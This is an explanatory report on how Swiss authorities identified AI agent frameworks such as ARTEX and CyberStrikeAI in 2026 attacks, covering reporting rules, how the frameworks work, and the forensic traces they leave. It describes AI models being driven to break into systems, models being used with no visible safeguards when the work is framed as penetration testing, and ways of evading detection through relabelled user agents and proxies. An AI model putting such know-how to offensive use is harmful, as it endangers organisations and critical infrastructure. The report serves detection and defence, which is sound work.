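# How Swiss authorities identified AI agents behind the 2026 cyberattacks

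## What the Swiss cybersecurity office announced in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its first confirmed cases of cyberattacks carried out with the help of AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, runs them with software tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. The NCSC said attackers had used these agents against companies and operators of critical infrastructure in Switzerland. It expected more such attacks and told organisations how to prepare.

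The NCSC's public notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, is short. It does not list forensic indicators (traces an investigator could look for) or explain how anyone confirmed that an agent had taken part in a particular case. In the only sentence about recognising such tools, the office says it shares technical indicators with operators of critical infrastructure. Anyone who wants to know how the Swiss authorities identified the agents has to use other evidence and read the notice closely for what it commits the office to.

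### The office and its director

The NCSC is the Swiss government's competence centre for cybersecurity and the first point of contact for businesses, public services, schools and the general population. It is abbreviated BACS in German (for Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit), OFCS in French and UFCS in Italian. According to the NCSC's *The National Cyber Security Centre*, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided in December 2022 to turn the centre into a federal office and move it to the defence department, and the change took effect on 1 January 2024.

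Florian Schütz has directed the office since that day. He had been the government's cybersecurity delegate since 2019 and had headed the centre in its earlier form from July 2020, according to the NCSC's *Director of the National Cyber Security Centre*. His interviews include several facts about the cases that are not in the notice.

A British authority with the same English name also published an alert about AI-assisted attacks on 24 November (Radar Digital, *Switzerland confirms first attacks with AI agents*, 2026), so the two are easy to confuse in English-language coverage.

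### Agents, intrusions, logs and indicators

In a conventional intrusion, a person or a fixed script, rather than an AI model, chooses the steps. Much of this work was automated long before AI agents existed. The trade outlet ITbranschen lists familiar examples: networks of hijacked computers that scan the internet for weak systems, malware that spreads without help, and scripts that try one password after another. An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. When a test for a certain flaw fails, a script moves on to the next server on its list, whereas an agent reads the error message, may conclude that the server runs a different version of the software, and picks another tool. Automation alone is therefore poor evidence of AI, since ordinary scripts also produce floods of requests within a minute.

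The evidence for telling the two apart is often in logs, which are a system's time-stamped records of requests, logins and file access. A typical entry on a web server includes the time, the network address the request came from, the page or file requested and the server's response. It doesn't show whether a person, a script or a model decided to send the request. Investigators have to infer that from the content, order and timing of many entries, or from traces of a particular program.

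A technical indicator is a trace that someone can search for in records, such as a network address, a request pattern or a tool's signature. *IoC, IoA and IoF*, by the Swiss foundation Switch, distinguishes indicators of attack from indicators of compromise. Indicators of attack, such as commands disguised by encoding, are signs that an attack is under way or about to begin. Indicators of compromise, such as malicious network addresses and file hashes (short codes that identify a file), are evidence of a past attack. The NCSC has not said publicly which kind it passes on.

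In Switzerland, critical infrastructure includes energy and water supply, rescue services, telecommunications, transport, banks, insurers, government and public administration, according to the NCSC's *Glossary*. A cantonal authority can therefore be a critical infrastructure operator, just as a power company can.

Article 5 of the Swiss Information Security Act, as summarised in an NCSC document on the federal handling of incidents, defines a cyberattack as an incident that someone causes on purpose and that harms the confidentiality, availability or integrity of information, or the ability to trace how it was processed. The definition includes break-ins that exploit a flaw or use malware, and it applies whatever tool the attacker chooses. A victim can therefore prove that it suffered a cyberattack without knowing whether an AI agent was involved, which requires separate evidence.

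### Identification and attribution

Identification here means establishing that an AI agent was used, while attribution means establishing who used it. They require different evidence, and one can succeed without the other. ITbranschen describes an operation in which the security company Dream found simplified Chinese, which raised suspicion of a link to China, but Dream did not formally attribute the operation to any Chinese state actor.

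The NCSC claimed only to have identified the AI agents used in the Swiss cases. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Schütz told the public broadcaster SRF that week that it remained unclear who was behind the attacks. These statements are consistent because the agents are publicly available, so even firm evidence that a particular agent was used leaves many possible users. Some of those users are not hostile, since security specialists run the same software in penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

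### What the notice states about the cases

The notice contains only a few facts about the cases, mixed with general descriptions of what AI agents can do, assessments of the threat, and advice. Most of the facts are in the opening paragraph and the two sentences after it.

The office had received its first reports of such attacks "in recent days". The victims were various organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, in at least two sectors. In every attack known to the office, the attackers had compromised the victim's systems by using AI agents. They had used "Agentic Offensive Frameworks", the office's term for AI agents built to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

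That last statement is the most informative about identification. It attributes the attacks to a class of tool, whereas a statement that AI played some role would also cover an attacker who asked a chatbot to polish a phishing email. Somebody must have had grounds for the attribution, whether traces of a program or behaviour that seemed to fit one. The notice doesn't indicate which, and it doesn't name the framework used in any of the cases. Further down, it lists two products, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, as examples of agents accessible over the internet, but it states no link between them and the Swiss victims.

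The notice also omits the number of cases, the dates of the attacks, the names of the sectors, the flaws that let the attackers in, and the damage. Schütz provided some of these details within days, but his figures did not quite match the notice because one of the five attacks he counted had failed.

Confidentiality partly explains why the office disclosed so little. A spokesperson told the news agency Keystone-SDA in early December that the office treats reports as confidential and does not comment on individual incidents. It publishes information about incidents only where this helps protect against cyber threats or where the victims agree, according to Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026). This policy explains why the office did not name the victims. It explains less well why the office did not say how it identified the agents, because describing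 an agent's requests need not expose any victim. The office may have feared that attackers would read such a description and change their tools, though it has not publicly given that reason.

The NCSC is generally willing to tell people what to look for. Its *Hot topics* include a series from July 2026 on how to spot AI-generated images, texts and websites, and a warning of 18 November about a critical flaw in Java, which gives the flaw's catalogue number. At the end of November, the notice on AI agents was still the newest item on that list, and no public set of indicators had followed it.

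### What it states about agents in general

News reports most often quoted the passages on how fast and adaptable the attackers' tools are, but the grammar shows that these passages describe AI agents in general, not the Swiss cases. After naming the frameworks, the NCSC switches to the present tense and describes what "such AI agents" do. It uses "for example" to introduce both their tasks (searching for vulnerabilities, selecting tools, evaluating results and planning the next steps) and the weaknesses they exploit (standard or easily guessed passwords and known vulnerabilities). It says they "often" need only a fraction of the time a human would and "can" switch to another known method when they meet a defence. The German text hedges in the same places, with *beispielsweise*, *oftmals* and *können*.

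These statements are about a type of software in general. Someone could have written them after reading its documentation or testing it in a laboratory, even if no one had ever attacked a Swiss organisation. Some coverage presented them as findings about the Swiss attacks. YAC News' *Switzerland confirms first AI-agent attacks, with four of five breaching systems* (2026) reported that "in the Swiss cases, according to the office," the agents had exploited weak passwords and known flaws, but the office had not written that. The same article correctly notes that the notice does not explain how the office established AI involvement.

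The slip matters because speed and adaptability are traits an investigator might look for in a log. If the NCSC had reported that a victim's records showed an attacker changing methods within seconds of each failure, readers could have reasonably guessed how it recognised an agent. What it published is equally compatible with that and with a case in which nobody measured the attacker's speed and the evidence was a tool's signature.

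### The assessment of the threat

According to "assessments by the NCSC", a clear shift in the threat is emerging, in which AI greatly increases the speed of common attack methods. The office does not mention new methods. It expects successful attacks to become more frequent and considers all types of organisation possible targets. According to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026), Schütz later said he did not expect an "apocalypse" of attacks, although they were gaining in speed and intensity.

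The office supported its assessment with one figure, a near doubling since October 2026 in the number of AI agents accessible via the internet. As YAC News pointed out, the office published neither the count nor the method behind it. The figure covers available agents, which may be idle or used by authorised testers, but it is easily misread as a measure of attacks. Inside IT reported the figure accurately but wrote in a subheading that attacks had doubled.

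The cases themselves provide little evidence for the predicted "higher success rate". Victims are more likely to notice successful intrusions than failed ones, so the first few reports will tend to make any method look effective. By 2 December the office had counted ten affected institutions, with three successful attacks among them.

### "With the assistance of" an agent

The English notice describes an attack that "was carried out with the assistance of an AI agent". The German version, BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, uses the equivalent phrase *mit Unterstützung eines KI-Agenten*. The wording implies that a person was involved but doesn't specify how much that person did. The attacker could have typed in a target and left the agent to do the rest, or run the break-in by hand and used the agent only to scan for ways in. Elsewhere the notice leans towards the more autonomous reading,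 since it attributes the successful compromises to the use of agents and describes frameworks that work "independently". But that word appears in the general description, not in an account of a specific Swiss case, so it remains unclear how much a human directed any of the Swiss attacks.

On the news site Watson, Kleinschmidt (2026) reported the notice under the title *«Wendepunkt»: Erstmals greifen KI-Agenten kritische Infrastrukturen in der Schweiz an*, which presents the agents as the attackers. The page also uses the phrase *Cyberangriffe durch KI-Agenten*, cyberattacks "by" AI agents. Whether agents carried out an attack or only assisted in it affects what an investigator would have to show. Traces of an agent in the scanning phase establish that an agent assisted, but not who or what chose the files to steal a day later.

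The English wording is also more ambiguous than the German. Most readers will take "the NCSC has confirmed cases" to mean that the office did the confirming. The German, *verfügt erstmals über bestätigte Fälle*, means that the office has, for the first time, cases that have been confirmed. BACS does not state who confirmed them. It could have been the office's own analysts, a victim's IT staff or a security firm that the victim hired.

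### The advice, and the need for a flaw

The notice ends with six recommendations:

- Expose fewer systems to the internet, and restrict access to the rest by country or by a list of approved addresses.
- Patch critical flaws in internet-facing systems quickly, with a limit of 24 hours after the update comes out.
- Protect every internal service that is reachable from outside, such as webmail, with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) or with passkeys, which replace the password by a cryptographic key.
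- Give each account the lowest access rights that will do.
- Watch for departures from the usual behaviour of users, applications and systems, and for unusual data volumes.
- Commission or carry out regular penetration tests.

All this should be done "without delay" according to the English text, but the German *zeitnah* is milder, closer to "promptly". Apart from the short deadline for updates, almost everything in the list would also fit a warning about human attackers. Even the fifth item, on detection, covers anything abnormal, so a company that followed it would be more likely to notice an intruder but would still not know whether it was an agent.

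Schütz explained the advice to SRF by saying that without a vulnerability, "even an AI agent cannot get into a system", as quoted by YAC News. For this to be true, vulnerabilities must include guessable passwords as well as programming errors. His point is reassuring for defenders, who can keep agents out by the same means as other attackers, but it removes one possible way of identifying them. If agents get in through the same known flaws and weak passwords that people and scripts have exploited for years, investigators will seldom be able to tell from the method of entry whether the attacker was an agent, a person or a script.

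## How reports of attacks reach the office

A victim has to report an attack before the NCSC can recognise an AI agent behind it. According to the November notice, the office learned of the Swiss cases from reports it had just received. The notice mentions no other source. Some victims were operators of critical infrastructure, who are required by law to report certain attacks. Others were companies that reported voluntarily. What the office could learn about the attackers' tools depended first on what the victims had noticed and recorded.

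### The duty to report

Since 1 April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report certain cyberattacks to the NCSC within 24 hours of discovering them. Parliament adopted this duty on 29 September 2023 by amending the Information Security Act, according to the NCSC's *Legal basis for the reporting obligation*. The Federal Council set out the details in an ordinance, *Verordnung über die Cybersicherheit* (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 2025), and the NCSC published a commentary on it under the same title (BACS, 2025).

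The reporting duty applies to energy and drinking water suppliers, transport companies, and cantonal and communal administrations, among others, according to the NCSC's *Information on the reporting obligation* (2025). Some smaller operators are exempt, including universities with fewer than 2,000 students and gas network operators that transport less than 400 gigawatt-hours a year. In a few fields, such as postal services and medical laboratories, the exemption covers organisations with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million francs. Public authorities, banks and insurers have no size exemption.

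An operator must report an attack if at least one of four conditions applies:

- The attack endangers the operator's functioning, because staff or outsiders face system outages or because the operator can continue only with emergency plans.
- Unauthorised people have viewed, altered or disclosed business-relevant information, or the victim has had to notify a data breach under data protection law.
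- The attack went undetected for more than 90 days and shows signs of having prepared the way for further attacks.
- The attack involved blackmail, threats or coercion against the operator or people working for it.

According to the BACS commentary, the office wanted criteria that operators could recognise as directly as possible. All four concern the effects or circumstances of an attack, regardless of the attacker's tools. A power company must therefore report an attack in which a person copies its customer files with a stolen password, but need not report one in which an agent tries every known flaw on its web server without success.

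Since 1 October 2025, an operator that fails to report an attack has risked a fine of up to 100,000 francs. The NCSC may file a criminal complaint only if it has first contacted the operator and then issued an order, and the operator has responded to neither, according to the NCSC's *Six-month reporting obligation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructures* (2025). An operator that reports on time but overlooks an AI agent has still complied with the law, because it has to report only what it knows.

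### From discovery to a complete report

The 24-hour reporting period starts as soon as an attack is discovered, whatever the day or hour. If the IT staff of a cantonal administration discover late on a Saturday that someone has copied tax files from a server, the administration must report what it knows by late Sunday, even if that is little more than which server the files came from and when they were copied. The office puts speed before completeness because it wants to warn other organisations early.

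An organisation reporting an attack would normally use a form on the Cyber Security Hub, the platform through which the NCSC exchanges information with operators. On request, the office forwards the report to other authorities that the victim must also notify, such as the financial market regulator, according to the NCSC's *How should it be reported?*. Organisations that do not want to register with the Hub can use an e-mail template instead. They may also have an outside firm report for them, provided that the NCSC can contact the person behind the report and is satisfied that the report is true. When a report arrives outside the Hub, the office informs the registered contact person, who can then expose a hoax. These checks help to establish that an attack took place, but not whether an AI agent was involved.

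The administration has 14 days from its first report to add missing details. If gaps remain, the office asks it to fill them or confirm that the information does not exist. A victim that kept no logs can therefore complete its report without any evidence of whether the attacker was an AI agent or a person.

The first reports came in only days before the November notice, so some victims may still have been within their 14 days when it appeared. The director's figures two days later differed slightly from those in the notice, possibly because of late additions or a new report. Constantin noted that the broadcaster SRF gave no reason for the change.

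### What a victim must describe

The ordinance requires the victim to give the date and time of the attack and of its discovery, and "information on the attacker" (*Angaben zum Angreifer*). The victim must state whether the attack involved blackmail, threats or coercion and whether anyone has filed a criminal complaint. The victim must also rate the damage to the availability, integrity and confidentiality of its information on a scale from low to severe, and describe the effect on its operations.

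The office interprets "information on the attacker" as technical data. The BACS commentary lists network addresses, the web addresses of suspicious pages, file hashes, virus signatures, anomalies in network traffic and suspicious behaviour by software. Victims must attach such information if they have it. Traces of an agent, such as the address of the server that ran it or an odd pattern of requests, would fit most naturally here, though a victim could supply them without realising that they came from an agent.

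Neither the ordinance nor the commentary's explanation of what a report must contain mentions AI. Only organisations registered with the Hub can use the online form, according to *Critical infrastructure cyberattacks must be reported* (2025), a page on kmu.admin.ch, the government's portal for small and medium-sized businesses. The NCSC may therefore have added a question about AI that outsiders cannot see. If it has not, a victim might still mention a suspected AI agent when describing the attack. Otherwise somebody has to discover the agent later, by asking the victim follow-up questions or comparing its records with traces from another attack.

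Before November, the NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2026/1* (2026) had described attackers who systematically used AI to make their content personal and credible. Victims of this kind of fraud usually have the message and can forward it. After a break-in, the victim has nothing comparable to forward, and the evidence may be scattered across thousands of log entries that they have not yet read.

Operators are also allowed to leave out professional or business secrets and anything that would incriminate them. These protections make it easier to report an attack honestly, but they mean a formally complete report can lack details an investigator would want.

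### Who examines the evidence

The NCSC runs a national response team that analyses attacks to find out quickly which methods the attackers used and what they were after. The team can examine system logs, malware and network monitoring data, and can work at the victim's premises if necessary. An analyst with this access would have a reasonable chance of recognising an AI agent.

The office does not examine every victim's systems. Operators decide whether to accept its help, and the law allows that help only when an attack endangers the functioning of the infrastructure. Private operators qualify only if they also cannot get equivalent help on the market in time. BACS's *Prozesse des Bundes zur koordinierten Cybervorfallbewältigung*, which describes how federal bodies handle incidents, confirms that the office does not take on work that private providers can do within a reasonable time. A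 bank with a security firm under contract would probably have that firm read its logs, and the office might see only the firm's conclusions.

The office may therefore have checked some of the November cases much more closely than others. Its analysts may have gone through the logs in one case and accepted a security firm's finding in another. The NCSC has not said how many of the cases its team examined.

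Evidence from one victim can also help others, because the office sends operators technical indicators, including some that are not yet public, through automatic exchange systems. The commentary's examples of indicators include malware signatures, connections to known malicious addresses, unusual changes to files and suspicious logins. According to BACS's *Bericht zur Umsetzung der NCS 2025*, a progress report on the national cyber strategy, the Hub reaches more than 1,600 organisations and about 6,000 users.

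If the first victim's logs contained a recognisable trace of an attack framework, the office could circulate it, and a second operator could search its own records for it. Operators who reported later may therefore have already known what to look for. According to the notice, the office is in constant contact with national and international partners, so some of its indicators for AI tools may have come from attacks outside Switzerland.

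### Confidentiality and outside checks

An organisation that shares information through the Hub decides who else may see it. The office uses the Traffic Light Protocol, an international labelling scheme that runs from "clear", which allows unrestricted sharing, to "red", which limits information to the individual recipient. The NCSC decides whether to publish what the organisation has released.

In principle, the office may not publish or forward incident information containing data about persons or companies without consent, the law firm MME explains in *Update to the new Information Security Act*. The two exceptions apply only to forwarding. For information about an identifiable victim, the law is therefore stricter than the office's stated rule, which allows publication either to protect others or with the victim's consent. The office can still issue a general warning, as it did on 24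 November.

According to the BACS commentary, information about incidents is kept confidential because attackers could use it and because it could damage a victim's reputation. The first reason would apply to a detailed account of how the office recognised a particular framework.

People outside the office can therefore check very little. The law also exempts information that third parties supply in their reports from freedom of information requests, so a journalist cannot use such a request to obtain a company's report. Independent analysts cannot test the office's conclusion against the logs unless a victim releases them. The NCSC leaves it to victims to speak publicly, and most have little to gain from doing so. Technical details have become public only for the breach at the University of Lugano.

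### Companies that report voluntarily

Private individuals and companies outside critical infrastructure have no legal duty to report cyber incidents. The office encourages them to report anyway, because their reports help it recognise trends and take countermeasures, according to the NCSC's *FAQ*. The small and medium-sized companies among the November victims reported voluntarily, according to Constantin's account of SRF's interview with the director. Without their reports, the office would have known only about the attacks on critical infrastructure.

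A voluntary report may give the office less information, because the 14-day deadline and the formal request for missing details apply to organisations that are required to report. The provision on technical support concerns operators of critical infrastructure, so a small company that suspected an AI agent may have had to find the evidence itself or pay someone to look for it.

Voluntary reports far outnumber mandatory ones. The NCSC received 27,128 voluntary reports and 200 mandatory ones in the first half of 2026. BACS's *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026) gives 29,006 and 145 for the second half of 2025. Most of the voluntary reports have little to do with break-ins. About 90 per cent came from the general population, and fraud was by far the largest category.

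AI-agent cases are rare compared with these totals. By 7 December 2026 the office had received twelve reports of such attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Inside IT, equal to 6 per cent of the number of mandatory reports in the first half of the year. But the twelve arrived within roughly three weeks, and at the rate of early 2026 operators would file about 23 mandatory reports of all kinds in that time. The comparison is rough, because several of the twelve attacks failed and operators probably did not have to report those. One of the successful attacks took place in a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays researchers to find its weaknesses.

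### Attacks that never enter the count

The office can count an AI-agent attack only if the victim notices the attack, someone reports it and someone recognises the agent. Cases drop out at each step, and some kinds drop out more often than others, so the cases the office sees are not a representative sample. Schütz acknowledged the general problem in his editorial for the BACS half-yearly report, writing that a realistic assessment is possible only if victims consistently report incidents and someone systematically evaluates them.

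Many attacks never reach the office because the victim doesn't notice them. An agent that enters with a guessed password and copies a few files may look like an ordinary user, particularly if the company has assigned nobody to watch its logs. The 90-day criterion exists because some intrusions stay hidden for months. By the time someone discovers one, the logs from its first days may be gone, and those logs offer the best chance of telling who or what chose the steps.

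Half of the twelve AI-agent reports concerned cantonal authorities. Attackers may have been particularly interested in them, but the reports are weak evidence of this because some victims are more likely to report than others. Public bodies of any size must report attacks, and they had already submitted a quarter of the mandatory reports in the second half of 2025.

An attack can be reported without anyone recognising that an AI agent carried it out. The NCSC's statistics categorise reports by what happened to the victim. In the first six months of the reporting duty, 18.1 per cent of reports concerned attempts to overload a service, 16.1 per cent hacking and 11.4 per cent stolen login details. If an agent broke into a server in 2025, the attack would probably have been recorded as "hacking", alongside those by human intruders, unless someone had looked for signs of AI. Some earlier attacks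 by agents may still be recorded that way.

The November notice may have changed what victims looked for. An operator that had dismissed a burst of failed logins in October might have searched its records again after reading about AI agents or receiving the office's indicators. More reports in the following weeks could therefore mean more attacks, more attention to a kind of attack that was already happening, or both.

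## Attack tools and the traces they leave

The NCSC attributed the Swiss attacks to agentic offensive frameworks, a term Google's threat researchers had already used in *ARTEX and Friends* (30 October 2026). Such a framework can leave its name in a victim's log or respond from a server that investigators already know. Many attacks leave neither trace, partly because of how the frameworks work.

### How a framework works

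An agentic offensive framework connects a language model, usually a separate product, to hacking tools. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) describes ARTEX as an orchestration layer that works with whichever model its operator chooses.

The operator types a goal in ordinary language, such as getting into a company's customer records. The framework passes the goal to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model picks one, perhaps a program that lists the company's servers on the internet. The framework runs the program and returns the output to the model, which plans the next step. If the output includes an old customer portal, the model may choose a tool that checks the portal for known flaws. The loop continues until the model reaches the goal or has nothing left to try, or until the operator stops it.

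Some frameworks divide this work among several agents. In PentAGI, an open-source testing tool, one agent receives the goal and directs three others, according to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*. The first looks up known vulnerabilities, the second plans the attack, and the third runs the commands.

A conventional vulnerability scanner works through a list of checks that a programmer wrote in advance. It can skip or repeat a check only in situations the programmer foresaw. With a framework, the model chooses the sequence of steps during the attack, so two runs against the same target can take different routes. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) gives an example from Microsoft's analysis of a break-in at an internet provider. After a probe of a database service failed, the agent changed two technical settings, including how long it waited for an answer, and tried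 again. Decipher adds that a person may still have guided the operation as a whole.

The tools contact the victim, so the victim's logs record their requests. The operator's instructions and the model's replies would be the most direct proof that a model chose the steps, but they stay on the attacker's server and with the company that runs the model, if there is one. Vehent points out that attackers can run open-weight models, which anyone may download, on their own machines. In those cases no outside company has a copy of the instructions or replies.

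### ARTEX

ARTEX is the newer of the two products that the NCSC named as examples. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

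The developer said ARTEX was for authorised security testing. On 8 October, after reports of abuse, the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and took the original code offline. Most public knowledge of ARTEX therefore comes from security companies and the FBI, which studied copies of it or the servers of people who used it.

ARTEX has no model of its own. The FBI lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models ARTEX can use. Inexpensive DeepSeek models were the most common on installations that attackers controlled. The FBI attributes the models' popularity partly to a lack of visible safeguards when the operator presents the work as penetration testing.

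According to the FBI, attackers were using ARTEX by August 2026. They used it against South Korean financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. Microsoft linked it to a Chinese state-aligned group that compromised ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. The FBI said in its alert of 13 November that this compromise had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, but the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted six days later mentions only attempted sign-ins. According to Greig, Amazon described another group that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models and then used the stolen keys to pay for further thefts.

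Removing the original did little to limit the tool's availability. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, and by 24 November users had forked it more than 6,900 times, creating independent copies they could change, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). There is also a commercial version.

### CyberStrikeAI

In *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic for signs of attacks, dates CyberStrikeAI's first published code to 8 November 2025. The tool's developer, who uses the name Ed1s0nZ, described it as a security testing platform that combines more than 100 existing tools with an AI system to coordinate them. The project page included an instruction to run it only on systems that users owned or had permission to test.

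Team Cymru assessed that the tool's developer, who is based in China, has some ties to the Chinese government. Its evidence includes that the developer won an award from China's national vulnerability database, later removed the award from a public profile, and shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a firm that reportedly works for Chinese state agencies. These ties could help explain who adopted the tool first, but they are weak evidence of who was behind any particular attack, because anyone could download it.

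The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and withdrew the open-source version about two months later because attackers had abused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal and that some of these forks remained online.

Two companies documented that abuse in detail. Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which attackers used the framework after breaking in and then took over whole networks. Microsoft also traced the intrusion at the internet provider to CyberStrikeAI. The attackers there were querying subscriber records within minutes of the first command that investigators recovered.

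### How researchers count reachable agents

Operators usually control a framework through a console, a web page on the server where the framework runs. If the console is open to the internet, it responds even to visitors without a password. The response may contain a banner, which is a short text naming the software, or the small icon that browsers display beside a page's title.

Researchers use these responses to count installations. They send a harmless request to many public addresses, save the responses and count the addresses whose response matches that of a known framework. Team Cymru searched for CyberStrikeAI's banner. The security company Intezer searched stored scan data for ARTEX's icon, which stays the same even in renamed forks.

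Two other companies, Censys and Check Point, published counts of ARTEX on 5 November. Censys's figure appears in Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), and Check Point's appears in its *Inside ARTEX* (2026).

| Source | Tool | Period or date of publication | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Cymru | CyberStrikeAI | 20 January to 26 February 2026 | 21 addresses over the period |
| Lake | ARTEX | 5 November 2026 | 1,465 exposed servers |
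| Check Point | ARTEX | 5 November 2026 | 1,608 live systems; 2,557 that had hosted it at some point |
| Intezer, reported by The Hacker News | ARTEX | 1 June to 24 November 2026 | 8,427 addresses over the period; about 4,200 online in the last week |

The two counts of live ARTEX systems from 5 November are within about 10 per cent of each other, which suggests that the method is fairly reliable for a snapshot. Totals over a longer period are harder to interpret because Intezer counted addresses, so it counted a console twice if the console moved to another server. Half the consoles stayed reachable for no more than eight days.

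Every such count also misses consoles behind a firewall or on a private network. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), reports that ARTEX originally left its console open to the internet by default. An operator who closes the console can still attack but is no longer counted, so the count depends on how careless operators are as well as how many there are.

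### The near doubling since October

The NCSC reported a near doubling since October 2026 but gave no totals or method. Its notice refers to agents "such as" ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, so the count may include other tools. The office may have scanned the internet itself or used a partner's data. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), published the day after the notice, reports that the non-profit had recently begun scanning daily for 15 such frameworks.

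Growth on this scale is plausible, but its size depends heavily on whether "since October" means since early October or since the end of the month. Intezer's figures imply that 831 ARTEX addresses had appeared before the developer removed the code on 8 October. By 24 November the total was ten times as high. If new consoles appeared at a steady rate after the removal, the total would have been about 4,500 at the end of October and would have slightly less than doubled by 24 November. The office may also have counted only the agents online on a given day, or included tools that were spreading more slowly than ARTEX.

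The figure supports the NCSC's conclusion that these publicly available tools are becoming more widespread, since more people had set up a framework and left it reachable. It does not establish that attacks doubled, because the numbers of consoles and attacks can change independently. If a hundred students installed ARTEX to see how it works, the count would rise by a hundred without any attacks. Conversely, McCarthy and Ramati linked a single operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations within about three weeks.

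To measure attacks, the office would need to count incidents the same way over time. Its first reports of AI-agent attacks were so recent that it had no earlier Swiss figure for comparison.

### Signatures in a victim's records

A signature is a recognisable feature that a tool leaves behind. For malware, investigators often use the hash of a malicious file found on the victim's computer as the signature. They can seldom identify ARTEX this way, because the framework runs on the attacker's server and leaves no copy on the victim's computer. Attackers may leave other files, such as small programs that accept commands, but attackers who don't use AI agents leave the same kinds of file.

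The more useful signatures are in the requests and in the names the agent gives to things it creates. Most web requests include a user agent, a line of text that identifies the program making the request. McCarthy and Ramati found that agents often labelled their own work with words such as "pentest", "probe" and "recon" in user agents, usernames and the names of cloud resources. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" in its notices. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) adds that the word "artex" may appear in user agents and file names. A company with intact logs could search for these words in minutes.

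Some labels also contain a task number that rises as the agents work, which can help link attacks on different victims. If one company finds an account whose name ends in task 4,100, and another finds one from the next day that ends in task 4,250, both attacks may have come from the same installation. McCarthy and Ramati used such a counter, an unusual build of a programming library and overlapping network addresses to group attacks into one campaign. They gave each link a confidence level because none of these signs was conclusive by itself.

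However, operators can easily change labels by editing a fork's code, and some agents vary them on their own. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions of ARTEX that operators had built from 11 forks. It found agents that changed their user-agent string with each burst of login attempts, according to The Hacker News. The absence of a known label is therefore poor evidence that no agent took part.

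The presence of a label is better evidence, but it can still be wrong. Any program can send any user agent, so a person with an ordinary script could add the word "artex" to mislead investigators. There is little sign that attackers do this often, and they would gain little from it. Frameworks that run conventional tools may be a more common problem. If the model runs a well-known scanner, the victim's log may contain only that scanner's signature, just as it would if a person had started the scanner.

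### Server addresses

A network address can tie an intrusion to a framework even when the requests have no label. An analyst can look up an unfamiliar address from the victim's log in scan data to see whether it was returning CyberStrikeAI's banner on the day of the attack. Because the log and the scan are independent records, a match in both address and date is fairly strong evidence that the server involved in the attack was running the framework.

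Team Cymru linked CyberStrikeAI to attacks on firewalls without a victim's logs. Amazon had published the address of a server used in the attacks, and Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI's banner there. Internet traffic records then showed the server communicating with firewalls of the type under attack. Team Cymru's location data place the server in Switzerland, but that does not connect it to the November cases. An attacker can rent a server in almost any country, and Team Cymru last saw this one running CyberStrikeAI on 30 January 2026.

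The FBI warns that a cloud provider may reassign an attacker's address to a harmless customer, and it advises organisations to check an address before blocking it. The median console lifetime is eight days, so a match between an address found in an October scan and one used in a late November attack would be weak evidence. Several people may also share one server, so the person running the framework may not be the attacker.

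Attackers can also hide the server's address. In the campaign that McCarthy and Ramati described, almost every request came through a different proxy, an intermediary that passes on traffic under its own address. One target recorded more than 220 addresses, many of them from home internet connections. None of these addresses would have returned an ARTEX banner in a scan. McCarthy and Ramati concluded that sharing addresses did very little against such campaigns. If the NCSC's technical indicators for Swiss operators consisted mainly of addresses, they would have had the same weakness.

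The attacker's own server can provide much better evidence. According to Vehent, the security company CrowdStrike identified ARTEX in the South Korean attacks from configuration files and session histories that it recovered from the operators' infrastructure. Such files can show what the operator told the agents to do and what they did. Investigators can obtain them only if they find the server and it is poorly protected, or if the authorities seize it.

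### Authorised testers and human operators

Attackers and authorised testers use the same frameworks, so their work leaves the same traces. A Swiss hospital that follows the NCSC's advice to commission regular penetration tests may find "pentest" in its logs because of a contractor's test. Researchers who study the frameworks also run consoles, which makes attacks harder to identify.

An organisation can usually tell whether activity was an authorised test by checking its contracts and test schedules. The label is not reliable evidence, because attackers also use reassuring words. The FBI has seen user agents containing terms such as "authorized" and "security-scan". Authorisation also doesn't show whether an AI agent took part, since ARTEX involves an agent in both authorised tests and criminal attacks.

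A person can also use a framework without leaving the decisions to its model. CyberStrikeAI's description includes human oversight, and Decipher notes that the platform helps operators manage their access to hacked servers. The server's banner would be the same whether a person or the model made the decisions, so it shows that the framework was running but not how much of the attack the model directed.

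McCarthy and Ramati stress that unrelated operators use ARTEX. Two Swiss organisations with the same ARTEX label in their logs could therefore have had different attackers, unless a shared task counter or some other detail connected them.

### What the NCSC may have used

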